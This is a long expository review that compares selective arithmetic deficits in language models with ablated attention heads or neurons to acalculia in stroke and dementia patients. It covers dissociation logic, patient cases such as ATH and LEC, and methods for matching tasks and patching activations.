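# Selective arithmetic deficits in language models with ablated components, compared with acalculia

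## What it means to damage a model's arithmetic

Ablation means switching off part of a trained neural network, by setting its activation to zero or to an average, to see which abilities fail. Researchers ablate parts of a language model and then test its arithmetic, much as neuropsychologists have long tested patients with acalculia, the loss of the ability to calculate after brain damage. In both cases, researchers look for selective damage, in which one numerical ability fails while another remains intact.

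A language model that completes "15+37=" with 52 and "84/12=" with 7 can start getting most additions wrong, yet divide about as well as before, when one small part of it is switched off. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, produced this pattern in Meta's Llama-7B. The intact model solved 96.8% of their two-digit additions and 51.4% of their divisions. When they zeroed one of its 1,024 attention heads (units that copy information from one place in the text to another), addition fell to 42.9% and division only to 48.2%. Subtraction also fell, from 94.4% to 72.3%, so the damage was selective but not confined to one operation. Zeroing a different head had nearly the opposite effect, with division falling to 13.8% and addition only to 92.5%.

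### From "36+59=" to an answer

Language models of this kind are transformers, which first split their input into tokens that may be words, parts of words, digits or symbols. Llama-7B splits numbers into digits, so "36+59=" becomes six tokens. It also writes the answer one digit at a time, producing 9, adding it to the text, and then producing 5. Because the tens digits 3 and 5 add up to only 8, the model has to allow for the 1 carried from 6+9 before it has written the units digit.

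The model looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token, and the vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-7B. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the update at position $i$ in layer $l$ is

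$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + A_i^{l} + F_i^{l}$$

or in words: new state = old state + attention output + MLP output.

The attention output $A$ is the sum of the outputs of the layer's attention heads, which work independently of one another. Each head assigns a weight to every position up to the current one, takes the weighted average of vectors it computes from those positions, and adds a transformed version of the result to the vector at the current position. Only attention heads move information between positions. The model predicts the answer from the vector at the "=" sign, so any information it uses about the four digits and the plus sign must get there through attention heads.

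The output $F$ of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which many papers call a feed-forward network (FFN), comes from neurons that work on one position at a time. Llama-7B has 11,008 of them in each layer. Each neuron takes the inner product of the current state with its own fixed vector and passes the result through a non-linear function to get a strength $m_k$. It then adds a second fixed vector, multiplied by $m_k$, to the residual stream. For the problem "3+5=", Yu and Ananiadou found a neuron in layer 28 whose second vector favours the tokens "8", "eight" and "VIII", as well as the French "huit" and the German "acht".

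After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get one score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For "36+59=", the token "9" should have the highest probability.

Because a model's components add their outputs to a shared sum, removing one does not stop the rest. If an attention head's contribution becomes zero, the sum is still a vector of the usual length, so every later layer can process it. The model still produces probabilities for the next token, though they may now favour the wrong one.

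Removing a component also changes how later components respond, because they take the altered sum of earlier outputs as their input. When Yu and Ananiadou zeroed the attention head that addition depends on, the strength of a layer-28 neuron fell from 6.21 to 0.95, although they had not changed the neuron itself. An ablation score therefore measures the loss of the component together with the effects on everything downstream that relied on it.

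### What ablation and activation patching can show

The simplest form of ablation replaces an activation with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average over a set of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for most activations. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that some researchers object to both methods because zeros and averages push the network into states too far from any that real text would produce. An ablated model may therefore fail at addition because its later layers received an unusual input, rather than because the missing head held anything specific to addition.

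Activation patching avoids part of this problem by copying in an activation from a run on another real prompt. For example, a researcher can run the model on "59-36=" (answer 23) and store its activations, then run it on "59+36=" (answer 95) and overwrite one component's activation with the stored one. If the predicted first digit moves from 9 towards 2, that component carried information about the sign. Both prompts contain the same numbers, so patching a component that deals only with the digits should make no difference. To trace the second number instead, the researcher would keep the plus sign and change 36 to 16. The choice of prompt pair determines which content the experiment can detect. Ablation doesn't offer this control, because zeroing a head deletes whatever it carried, whether that was the sign, a digit or just the fact that the text is a sum.

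The direction of copying also matters. Suppose the addition is the behaviour under study. If copying an activation from the altered prompt into the addition run breaks the answer, this shows that the original activation was necessary there. Ablation also tests necessity. If copying an activation from the addition run into the altered prompt's run brings back the addition's answer, this shows that the activation was sufficient to restore it.

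Heimersheim and Nanda stress that spoiling a component can break an output even when restoring that component alone wouldn't repair it, and vice versa. They explain this with two logic gates. If an output needs both A and B (an AND gate), spoiling either one breaks it, but restoring only A doesn't repair it. If either A or B is enough (an OR gate), restoring either one repairs the output, but spoiling only A changes nothing.

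The second arrangement occurs in real models. Researchers have found backup heads, which contribute little until another head fails and then take over some of its work. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup restored about 70% of the lost contribution. A spared ability is therefore harder to interpret than a lost one. The collapse of addition in Llama-7B is decent evidence that the zeroed head normally helps with addition, but the survival of division is weaker evidence that the head plays no part in division, because another component may have compensated.

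Researchers use many such tests to assemble a circuit, the set of components they judge responsible for a model's behaviour on one task. They seldom claim to have found the smallest such set. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that ablating a circuit shows only that this intervention changes behaviour on the prompts tested, not that the behaviour has a unique location. Being able to read a number off an activation is even weaker evidence, because it establishes only a correlation and the model may never use the information.

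### Acalculia and the logic of dissociation

Acalculia is the loss of number or calculation ability after brain damage in someone who previously had it. In *Cognitive Rehabilitation of Acquired Calculation Disturbances*, Ardila and Rosselli (2019) distinguish it from developmental dyscalculia, in which the skills never form normally. They also distinguish two types of acalculia. In primary acalculia, the patient no longer grasps numerical concepts and cannot carry out the operations. In secondary acalculia, calculation fails because of another impairment, such as one in language, reading, attention or spatial perception. The same distinction is useful for models, since a network that can no longer identify a plus sign will fail at addition even if its ability to add is intact.

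Researchers have already applied clinical methods to damaged models. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), which studies language rather than number, uses a test battery based on aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. It borrows the question of which kind of breakdown follows damage to which component, but does not claim that the models have aphasia in the clinical sense.

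The central concept borrowed here is dissociation, which is damage that impairs one task much more than another. Here are invented scores, in per cent correct, for a model that adds numbers and decides which of two numbers is larger.

| | Comparing numbers | Adding numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 98 | 95 |
| After ablation | 93 | 40 |

The results in this table could arise even if addition and comparison depend on one shared component, so they don't establish that the ablated part is specific to addition. Suppose comparison needs 40% of the component's capacity and addition needs 80%. An ablation that leaves half the capacity would then impair addition and spare comparison. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, give the example of people who can walk normally but can hardly run. Nobody infers separate organs for walking and running, because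 running takes more of the same legs and lungs. Damasceno (2010), in *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders*, likewise warns clinicians that a gap between two scores may mean only that one task is easier.

However, damage to a shared component cannot impair comparison while sparing addition. Any damage that takes the component below the 40% that comparison needs also takes it below the 80% that addition needs. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, which Hans-Lukas Teuber defined in 1955. In this pattern, one patient fails task A but performs task B normally, and a second patient, with a lesion elsewhere in the brain, shows the reverse.

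*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives Schmidt and Biafora's short proof that a double dissociation rules out the single-capacity account. Let $p$ be the remaining capacity, and let the scores on the two tasks be $f(p)$ and $g(p)$, neither of which falls as $p$ rises. In a double dissociation, the first task's score is lower after damage 1 than after damage 2, while the second task's score is higher. But if the first task's score is lower after damage 1, then $p$ must also be lower, so the second task's score cannot be higher.

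The two heads in Llama-7B meet this test. Removing the first head hurts addition far more than removing the second does, and the reverse is true for division. Even the first ablation alone is hard to explain by task difficulty, because division was harder for the intact model, so a general weakening should have hurt division more than addition.

Teuber called double dissociation conclusive proof that functions are separate, but Martin Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, denies that it is proof at all. He argues that separate modules may be the best explanation of the pattern but are never the only possible one.

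Damage can abolish either of two abilities and spare the other even when they don't depend on separate subsystems. Chater and Ganis showed this with a flip-flop, the circuit that holds one bit in a computer's memory, by damaging it in every way their simplified model allowed. The device can either repeat each symbol it receives or hold on to one of them. Five forms of damage abolished only repeating, nine abolished only holding, and sixteen abolished both. Someone who saw only those scores would infer a separate subsystem for each task, but the device has just seven logic gates and no such division. Researchers who work on language models are better placed than that observer because they can inspect a model's internal connections as well as its scores.

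### Operations, number ranges and comparison

One question about damaged arithmetic is whether operations are separable, so that a model can lose addition and keep division. It is easier to show that arithmetic as a whole is separable from other abilities. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which ablating a sparse set of neurons in the middle and later layers sharply reduced arithmetic performance and left many other abilities comparatively unaffected. That result does not show whether different operations depend on different neurons, and there is reason to expect some overlap because a single neuron can take part in several arithmetic shortcuts.

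Damage might also affect only one range of numbers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes an ablation in Llama-3.1-8B, a later Meta model, that zeroed every MLP neuron in layer 18 except 28 that were important for addition. Accuracy on addition fell from 95% to 86%, and most of the errors involved larger numbers. According to the paper, this is because the 28 leave out some neurons whose responses repeat over longer numerical intervals. But the difficulty problem applies here too, because sums with larger numbers may need more of the same components.

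An ablation that impairs a model's calculation may also impair magnitude comparison, the ability to judge which number is larger. Both can fail in people. Ardila and Rosselli describe patients with primary acalculia who may report that 97 is greater than 112, because they judge the digits one by one and ignore their positions. A model that could no longer add but still ranked numbers correctly would evidently have kept some usable information about their size. If it failed at both, the ablation might have destroyed its representation of the numbers themselves. Comparison scores are also easier to misread than calculation scores, because comparison has only two possible answers and a model that guesses will be right about half the time.

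## What patients with acalculia lose and keep

Most research on acalculia tests the triple-code model, which Stanislas Dehaene proposed in 1992 and then developed with the neurologist Laurent Cohen. According to the model, people represent numbers in three ways: as strings of digits (35), as words ("thirty-five") and as approximate quantities. Representing approximate quantities requires neither digits nor words, and infants and many animals seem to do it too.

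Duricy, Durisko and Fiez (2025), in *The role of the intraparietal sulcus in numeracy*, summarise where the theory places each code in the brain. Recognising digits depends on the rear underside of both hemispheres. Number words depend on the language areas of the left hemisphere, and quantity depends on both parietal lobes, especially the cortex around a groove called the intraparietal sulcus.

The theory makes predictions about brain damage because different operations rely on different codes. Children learn the multiplication table by reciting it, so an adult can retrieve "three times seven is twenty-one" as a string of words. Schools don't usually teach subtraction this way. To solve 9−4, people are thought to work with the quantities themselves, as they do when they compare two numbers or estimate a result. Addition can use either method, because people remember many small sums but can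 also build up an answer, for instance by turning 6+5 into 6+4+1.

Damage to the verbal code should therefore impair multiplication more than subtraction and leave comparison and approximation intact. Damage to the quantity code should impair subtraction, comparison and approximation, and largely spare the multiplication table. In *Language and calculation within the parietal lobe*, Cohen, Dehaene and colleagues (2000) also predict that no patient should lose both multiplication and subtraction while keeping addition, or lose addition alone.

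Michael McCloskey's rival theory allows both patterns. He proposed that all arithmetic uses one abstract representation of what numbers mean, with a separate process for each of the four operations, so damage could remove any of them. This makes the theory harder to refute with patients' scores.

### Losing multiplication or losing subtraction

Cohen and colleagues tested their predictions on ATH, a 55-year-old woman. A stroke two years earlier had destroyed much of the language cortex in her left temporal and lower parietal lobes, but spared part of the left intraparietal sulcus and the right parietal lobe. She misread 53 of 103 numerals aloud, yet she often knew numbers that she couldn't say. When asked how many eggs are in a dozen, she said "sixteen" but wrote 12.

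The researchers then asked her to add, subtract and multiply the same 36 pairs of single digits. With spoken problems and answers, she got 27 multiplications wrong but only 3 subtractions. Her difficulty in saying numbers could have inflated the errors, so they repeated the test in written digits. She still got 17 multiplications wrong, but only 1 subtraction. Multiplication also produces larger answers, so they gave her subtractions with the same answers as the multiplications, and she again made only one error.

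But her advantage in subtraction disappeared under time pressure. In another test, each problem appeared for 2.5 seconds with a proposed answer, and she had to judge whether it was right. She made errors on 34% of the subtractions and 18% of the multiplications. Cohen and colleagues think the time limit was responsible, because she usually needed 5 to 10 seconds to subtract. She had therefore kept a slow way of working out subtractions, and a study using only the timed test would have reported the opposite dissociation.

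Lemer, Dehaene and colleagues (2003), in *Approximate quantities and exact number words*, compared two patients with each other and with 31 healthy people. BRI, a 45-year-old former secretary, had a dementia that affected her language and knowledge of meanings, with atrophy mainly in the left temporal and frontal lobes. LEC, a 76-year-old retired midwife, had suffered a haemorrhage in the left intraparietal region. She also had Gerstmann's syndrome, in which acalculia occurs with impaired writing, left-right confusion, and difficulty identifying one's own fingers.

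The table shows the percentage of simple problems that each patient got wrong. ATH's figures come from the written test, and those for healthy people come from the study of BRI and LEC.

| | Multiplication | Subtraction | Addition | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATH (stroke in left language cortex) | 47 | 3 | 3 | 61 |
| BRI (left temporal and frontal atrophy) | 78 | 17 | 9 | 94 |
| LEC (left intraparietal haemorrhage) | 6 | 19 | 0 | 33 |
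| Healthy people | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The patients BRI and LEC form a double dissociation, but their deficits differ in severity. BRI had lost most of her ability to multiply, whereas LEC still solved four out of five subtraction problems, and the difference between LEC's two scores is barely statistically significant.

BRI's wrong answers also leave some doubt about what she had lost. In 60% of her multiplication errors she gave the sum of the two numbers, for example answering "nine" to 4×5. She may have forgotten the multiplication table and added because she still knew how, or she may have lost the meaning of the multiplication sign. These are different deficits, but either could produce the same score.

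Division failed along with multiplication in both ATH and BRI. This makes sense if people divide by searching the multiplication table for a match. However, *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* (Dowker, 2023) cites a patient who had difficulty with multiplication but could still add, subtract and divide.

Dehaene and Cohen had already described a similar pair of patients, BOO and MAR, in 1997. BOO had a lesion beneath the cortex that disrupted well-rehearsed word sequences, including the multiplication table, but left subtraction relatively intact. MAR had a right parietal lesion but was left-handed, so the usual roles of the two hemispheres may have been reversed. He could count easily and remembered multiplication facts fairly well, but he could not solve even simple subtractions or find the number halfway between two others.

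### Exact answers, approximate answers and comparison

A person can lose exact arithmetic and still know roughly what the answer should be. Dehaene and Cohen (1991) described the patient NAU, who had a large left-hemisphere lesion and could not reliably add 2 and 2. Dowker recounts that he could still place numbers roughly correctly on a line, compare the sizes of two-digit numbers, and reject wildly wrong answers to additions.

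DRC, a patient Elizabeth Warrington described in 1982, had a milder deficit. After a stroke at the back of the left hemisphere, he had trouble retrieving number facts and did poorly on a standard test of whole-number arithmetic. He still understood the operations and how to carry them out. He also estimated results normally and did about as well as healthy people on tests of fractions, decimals and numerical reasoning.

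Lemer and colleagues compared exact and approximate addition by showing BRI and LEC single-digit additions, each with two answers to choose from. In the exact version, one answer was correct and the other was off by one or two. In the approximate version, both were wrong and the patient had to choose the closer one. With larger sums, BRI chose wrongly on 32.5% of the exact problems but only 5% of the approximate ones. However, she made more errors than healthy people when approximating small sums. The researchers suggest that small sums may have automatically triggered her damaged memory for exact answers.

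LEC scored normally on both versions, but at first she refused to approximate. She said she had to calculate the exact sum and then look for the nearest number. Her response times support this, because approximating took her 1.4 seconds longer than finding the exact answer. Her accuracy alone would have suggested that she could approximate normally. Accuracy could miss a deficit in an ablated language model in the same way, and there is no comparable response time to reveal it, because a standard model runs through the same layers for every token.

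The ability to compare numbers can survive even severe acalculia. ATH judged whether each of 176 two-digit numbers was larger or smaller than 55 and made no errors. Like healthy people, she answered faster when the number was further from 55. But she did worse with number words than with digits. On a test with pairs of numbers, she made 2 errors in 86 trials with digits, 10 in 86 with written words and 15 in 90 with spoken ones. Most of the errors with words came from pairs in which word order mattered, such as when she judged the French for 1,118 to be larger than the French for 1,610. She evidently still had a good sense of quantity but could not always work out the quantity from a long number name.

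LEC, by contrast, had great difficulty comparing quantities. When she saw two clouds of dots one after the other and had to choose the one with more dots, she performed at chance, even when one had twice as many as the other. She also made many errors when comparing digits. LEC had trouble perceiving several objects at once, a condition called simultanagnosia, which may partly explain her failure with dots but is a poor explanation for her errors with digits.

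LEC's pattern seems to be the rarer one. Duricy and colleagues collected 27 published cases of people with left parietal lesions and found impaired calculation in 22. Only 4 of the 25 people tested on approximation, which they took to include comparing digits or dots, had a deficit. All four had damage to the left intraparietal sulcus, although other patients with damage there approximated normally. Researchers tend to publish the most striking cases, so these numbers don't measure how common each deficit is among stroke patients. But Dowker also cites a study of 36 patients with focal lesions or degenerative brain disease, all of whom could still process quantity, including those with parietal lesions.

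### Losing numbers above four

In 1991, Cipolotti and colleagues described the clearest loss of a number range. Their patient, CG, had a left parietal lesion and could not deal with numbers above 4 at all. People can usually recognise up to three or four objects at a glance, an ability called subitizing, but have to count larger sets. CG might therefore have lost every number skill except subitizing.

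But her performance below the boundary doesn't fit that explanation. According to Lemer and colleagues, she could say how many dots were on a screen only if she counted them aloud while pointing. She had apparently kept the first few number words and could still count with them, but had lost the ability to recognize how many items were in a small group at a glance.

LEC had a related problem without losing the larger numbers. Healthy people needed 24 milliseconds more for each additional dot between one and three, whereas LEC needed 540. When the dots appeared for half a second, she sometimes saw one dot and answered "two". She could still do most simple arithmetic. *Numerical Cognition after Brain Injury* (Gosling, Demeyere and Dowker, 2023) likewise reports two patients with clear subitizing deficits who differed greatly in how well they could add.

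Brain damage does not always spare the ability to handle small numbers. Gosling and colleagues mention a patient with simultanagnosia who had serious trouble comparing very small or very large sets of objects but did better with sets of intermediate size. This patient's deficit involved visible objects rather than written numbers, so it is a weaker parallel for a language model than CG's deficit.

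A patient who seems to have trouble with a particular range of numbers may instead have trouble with a procedure that is more common in that range. Dowker describes a patient who could subtract large numbers when no borrowing was needed, but struggled to subtract smaller numbers when it was. If only the large problems on the test had required borrowing, this patient would have seemed unable to subtract large numbers.

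### Arithmetic without grammar

People can lose much of their language and still calculate, although the triple-code model ties multiplication to language. *Agrammatic but Numerate* (Varley and colleagues, 2005) describes three men with large lesions in and around the left language areas. They had severe difficulty with grammar and some difficulty with number words, but they could still carry out the basic operations and solve problems with brackets, in which the answer depends on the structure of the expression. Their ability to interpret that structure therefore did not depend on an intact grammar of sentences.

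LEC is close to the reverse case. Her spontaneous speech was normal and she named pictures within the normal range for her age, but she had other cognitive impairments, including poor verbal memory.

Group studies also find that aphasia and acalculia often occur together but can occur separately. Salillas, Benavides-Varela and Semenza (2023), in *The brain lateralization and development of math functions*, cite one study in which almost half of the patients with aphasia showed no sign of acalculia and another in which about a quarter showed none.

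In *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, Duricy, Durisko and Fiez (2025) studied 104 survivors of left-hemisphere strokes. Those with more severe aphasia tended to do worse on tasks with exact numbers, but not when judging which of two clouds had more dots. Damage to a large area of the frontal and temporal lobes was associated with poor performance on the exact-number tasks, but this association disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the severity of aphasia.

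This result may not contradict Varley's, because the two studies measured different abilities. The exact score combined simple calculation with recognising spoken numbers and writing numbers from dictation, so a language deficit could lower it even in someone who could still calculate. Duricy and colleagues suggest that the choice of tasks explains why their findings differ from reports of preserved calculation in people with language-area lesions. A language deficit could also lower a language model's arithmetic score if the score included problems written out in words.

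### How often operations dissociate in unselected patients

Single cases show that a deficit can follow brain damage, but to learn how often it does, researchers need patients they did not choose for unusual scores. Mihulowicz, Willmes and colleagues (2014), in *Single-digit arithmetic processing*, tested every eligible patient admitted to a German clinic over 33 months. All 45 had had a stroke within the previous two weeks, 21 in the left hemisphere and 24 in the right. The patients solved single-digit multiplications, additions with sums below 10, and simple subtractions.

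Five of the 45 patients had a significant dissociation between two operations. In four of them, one operation was impaired and the other was normal. The fifth was impaired in both, but significantly more in one.

- Three patients, two of them with right-hemisphere lesions, did worse at multiplication than at addition. The one with a left-hemisphere lesion also did worse at multiplication than at subtraction.
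- One patient did worse at subtraction than at addition.
- One patient failed at both addition and subtraction but could still multiply.

Most of the others scored near the maximum on all three operations, so the test could have missed mild dissociations, especially since it included only ten additions and did not measure response times.

Multiplication deficits are easier to find than subtraction deficits. Smaczny, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Arithmetic fact retrieval deficits in chronic stroke*, tested 92 people more than six months after a left-hemisphere stroke. Of these, 81 made at most two errors in subtraction and 77 made at most two in addition, which is within the normal range for both. Multiplication scores varied widely. An earlier study by the same group, of patients soon after a stroke, also found hardly any deficits in addition or subtraction.

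These results fit the triple-code model, because a lesion on the left would damage the verbal code but leave the quantity code in the right hemisphere intact. But multiplication may also just be harder, since healthy people in the study of BRI and LEC made about twice as many errors in multiplication as in subtraction. Patients like LEC and MAR, who were worse at subtraction, count against that explanation, but the group data contain very few such patients.

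Benavides-Varela, Pitteri and colleagues (2014), in *Right-hemisphere (spatial?) acalculia and the influence of neglect*, gave spoken problems to 24 patients with right-hemisphere strokes. Half of them had neglect, a failure to attend to the left side of space. The patients with neglect solved an average of 7.3 out of 10 multiplications and 9.2 out of 10 subtractions, while healthy people averaged 9.6 and 10. They still compared numbers almost perfectly, scoring 13.6 out of 14.

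The problems were spoken, so the patients' errors could not have come from overlooking digits on the left of a page. The patients without neglect did not differ significantly from healthy people on any single task, although their overall score was lower. An attention deficit may therefore account for some of the impairment, but the right hemisphere could also contribute to simple multiplication.

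The kind of error patients make can help show what each hemisphere does. Salillas and colleagues describe operations in which surgeons temporarily disrupted small areas of the brain with electrical stimulation. When they stimulated the right parietal lobe, patients tended to give another answer from the multiplication table, such as 8×3=32. Stimulation on the left produced near misses that were not in the same table, such as 8×3=25. The researchers think each error came from the hemisphere that was still working, with the left supplying memorised products and the right supplying estimates.

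### What critics of the triple-code model conclude

The most direct challenge to the theory comes from a patient with a selective deficit in addition, which Cohen and colleagues had said should not occur. Van Harskamp and Cipolotti described this patient in 2001, along with one who had lost mainly subtraction and another who had lost mainly multiplication. The three cases fit McCloskey's view, in which each operation has its own process, more easily than the view that addition relies on resources for memory and quantity. Dowker concludes more broadly that arithmetic consists of many components, almost any of which can fail independently.

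Other critics accept the distinction between memorised facts and quantity but question their proposed locations in the brain. Mihulowicz and colleagues studied patients with left-hemisphere damage. The lesions largely spared the areas that are most important for arithmetic under the theory, yet some of these patients could not calculate normally. Their deficits were associated mainly with damage to white matter, the fibres that connect brain areas. Multiplication and subtraction deficits were associated with damage to different pathways. The researchers conclude that the theory must include these connections, because cutting the fibres to an area can have the same effect as destroying the area.

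However, the evidence for separate pathways is thin. Only two of the left-hemisphere patients had a multiplication deficit, and the researchers' software could not directly test whether lesion maps differed between operations.

Klein and Knops included such connections in a revised theory in *The two-network framework of number processing* (2023). As Smaczny and colleagues explain, the theory assigns memorised facts to a network in the left hemisphere and quantity to a network that spans both hemispheres. Every task uses both networks, in proportions that depend on the problem and the person's training. Damage to one hemisphere should therefore rarely abolish the sense of quantity. LEC's case is hard to reconcile with this view because her main lesion was on the left. Lemer and colleagues suggest that some people may process quantity mainly on the left, or that the lesion had disrupted her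 right parietal lobe from a distance.

In the cases that Duricy and colleagues collected, calculation deficits were, if anything, more common in patients without clear damage to the intraparietal sulcus. This weakens another common assumption, that the sense of quantity is the foundation for all other numerical abilities. If it were, damage to that region should have impaired calculation as well as approximation.

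Most of these disputes concern anatomy, which has no direct counterpart in a language model. The patterns of failure are easier to apply to models. Each of the five below can be tested by ablation, and for each, at least one patient is an exception.

| Signature in an ablated model | Patient who shows it | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| One operation lost: the model fails at one operation but can still do another with the same numbers | ATH got 17 of 36 multiplications wrong but only 1 of 36 subtractions | NAU could not do any exact calculation reliably |
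| Exact calculation lost, approximation kept: answers are wrong but the model still prefers ones close to the correct result | NAU could not reliably add 2+2 but rejected wildly wrong sums | MAR remembered many multiplication facts but could not approximate |
| Comparison kept: the model can no longer calculate but still knows which number is larger | ATH made no errors in 176 comparisons with 55 | LEC made many errors when comparing digits and performed at chance with dots |
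| A number range lost: the model fails with some numbers even when the procedure is the same | CG could not deal with numbers above 4 | Dowker's example of a patient whose errors depended on borrowing rather than on the size of the numbers |
| Language kept: arithmetic fails but the model still handles ordinary text | LEC spoke normally but had impaired subtraction and comparison | ATH had aphasia as well as a multiplication deficit |

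## Choosing the tasks, finding the components and removing them

The five patterns of failure in patients suggest which tasks to give a model before and after an ablation. The tasks should include all four arithmetic operations, approximate calculation, comparison and number reading, plus a language task without numbers. The table gives an invented example of each, and every numerical answer has two digits.

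| Task | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 47+25= | 72 |
| Subtraction | 97-25= | 72 |
| Multiplication | 6*12= | 72 |
| Division | 864/12= | 72 |
| Approximate calculation | Is 47+25 closer to 70 or 90? | 70 |
| Magnitude comparison | Which is larger, 72 or 58? | 72 |
| Number reading | Write seventy-two in digits: | 72 |
| Language control | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |

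Researchers call the last task indirect object identification (IOI), because the model must name the person who receives the drink. They have mapped the components that perform it in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, so much of the evidence about ablation methods comes from this task.

An intact model can answer the approximation question by adding exactly and picking the nearer number, as the patient LEC did. The task is therefore informative only after an ablation has broken exact addition.

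### Matching the tasks

Cohen and colleagues gave ATH subtractions with the same answers as her multiplications, so that the size of the answers could not explain her errors. For a model that writes one digit at a time, the length of the answer matters too. If a damaged model gets each digit right 90% of the time, it will get 90% of one-digit answers right but only about 66% of four-digit answers. Products of two-digit numbers have three or four digits and differences have one or two, so multiplication could look more damaged than subtraction just because its answers are longer.

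Tokenization can have a similar effect. Some models represent 72 as a single token, while others split it into 7 and 2. If a model keeps two-digit numbers whole but splits longer ones, testing it on larger numbers also changes how many tokens it must read and write. Google's Gemma models split numbers such as 42, so Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, could not run several of their methods on Gemma for a task that required a two-digit number to be a single token.

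The tasks should also be about equally hard for the intact model. Llama-7B solved only 51.4% of its divisions before any ablation. When Yu and Ananiadou zeroed the head that addition depends on, addition accuracy fell by 53.9 points, which is more than division could have fallen even if the model had lost it completely. Measuring the loss as a share of intact accuracy avoids this problem. By that measure, addition lost 56% of its accuracy and division 6%, so the dissociation remains.

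When a model can guess, the score also needs a correction for chance:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{ablated accuracy} - \text{chance}}{\text{intact accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

A model that falls from 98% to 74% on a two-choice comparison task has lost half of its accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing. If a model starts near chance, its accuracy has little room to fall, so any ablation will seem to leave the task intact. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested five models on true-or-false logic problems, and the intact models scored between 57% and 88%. Ablating the circuit for this task did little more harm than ablating random components. Li and Subramani had expected this for Gemma 2 2B, which scored close to chance.

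A ceiling effect can create a false dissociation even when both tasks start at 100% accuracy. The model chooses the token with the highest logit, which is its score before the softmax. Suppose the correct answer leads the next-highest token by 6 logits in every comparison and by 2 in every addition, and an ablation reduces both leads by 3. Accuracy stays at 100% on comparison and drops to zero on addition, although the ablation did the same damage to both.

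Accuracy can miss the effects of removing a component. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) tested GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, where the correct name led the wrong one by 3.73 logits on average. Munigety used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, to find features that responded to particular names. Removing one of these features reduced the lead by 0.7 logits, but the model still got 98% of the prompts right with fifteen removed. Researchers should therefore report the lead as well as the accuracy. Testing only the problems that the intact model solves gives every task the same starting accuracy, but the leads can still differ.

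### Finding the components

In activation patching, the clean run uses the prompt under study, such as "59+36=" (answer 95). The patched run uses a corrupted prompt, such as "59+16=" (answer 75), with one component's activation copied in from the clean run. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count letters, gives a formula for the share of the clean behaviour that this restores:

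$$\text{share restored} = \frac{\text{patched score} - \text{corrupted score}}{\text{clean score} - \text{corrupted score}}$$

Each score measures how well the model produces the clean prompt's answer. The corrupted score comes from running the corrupted prompt with nothing copied in. For example, if the digit 9 leads 7 by 4 logits in the clean run, trails it by 2 in the corrupted run and leads it by 1 in the patched run, the component restores (1+2)/(4+2), or half, of the difference between the clean and corrupted scores.

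Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to its token vectors. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends swapping tokens instead, because this produces an ordinary prompt with its own definite answer.

Li and Subramani paired each addition with a different addition, so both prompts contained a plus sign. Such pairs can easily miss components that encode which operation to perform. They also pick out components that just read the digits, which subtraction presumably also needs. A researcher who wants components specific to addition also needs pairs that differ only in the sign.

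Exact patching is slow because every component needs its own run on every prompt. Qwen3-4B, a model from Alibaba, has 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks in total (an MLP block is all the neurons in one layer). Patching each of them on 1,000 prompts would take almost 1.2 million runs, and patching each of the model's 350,208 neurons would take about 350 million.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and then makes one backward pass, a calculation that shows how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each activation. For one component, the estimate is

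$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot (a' - a)$$

or in words: estimated effect = sensitivity of the output × change in the activation. Here $M$ is the output score, $a$ is the activation in the run that the researcher wants to alter, and $a'$ is its value in the other run.

The estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly with the activation. For example, if the output is $M = a^2$ and the activation $a$ goes from 1 to 3, the sensitivity at the start is 2, so the estimated effect is $2 \times (3 - 1) = 4$, but the real effect is $3^2 - 1^2 = 8$.

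Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching estimates with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest real effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread in real effects. Most of the error came from how later layers responded, so examining the component itself revealed little of it. One head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest real effect on IOI, but attribution patching ranked it 27th.

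Zhang and Wang reduced the error by adding a term for the curvature of the output, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ holds the second derivatives of $M$. This requires one more backward pass, and it lowered the error on IOI in Llama-3.1-8B from 19.8% to 8.4%. According to *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2, so exact patching of a short list of components could catch many of the mistakes.

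A ranking of components that works well for patching may still be a poor guide to what happens when a researcher switches them off. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that gradient-based methods that did well when the test copied in activations from another prompt did much worse when it set activations to zero.

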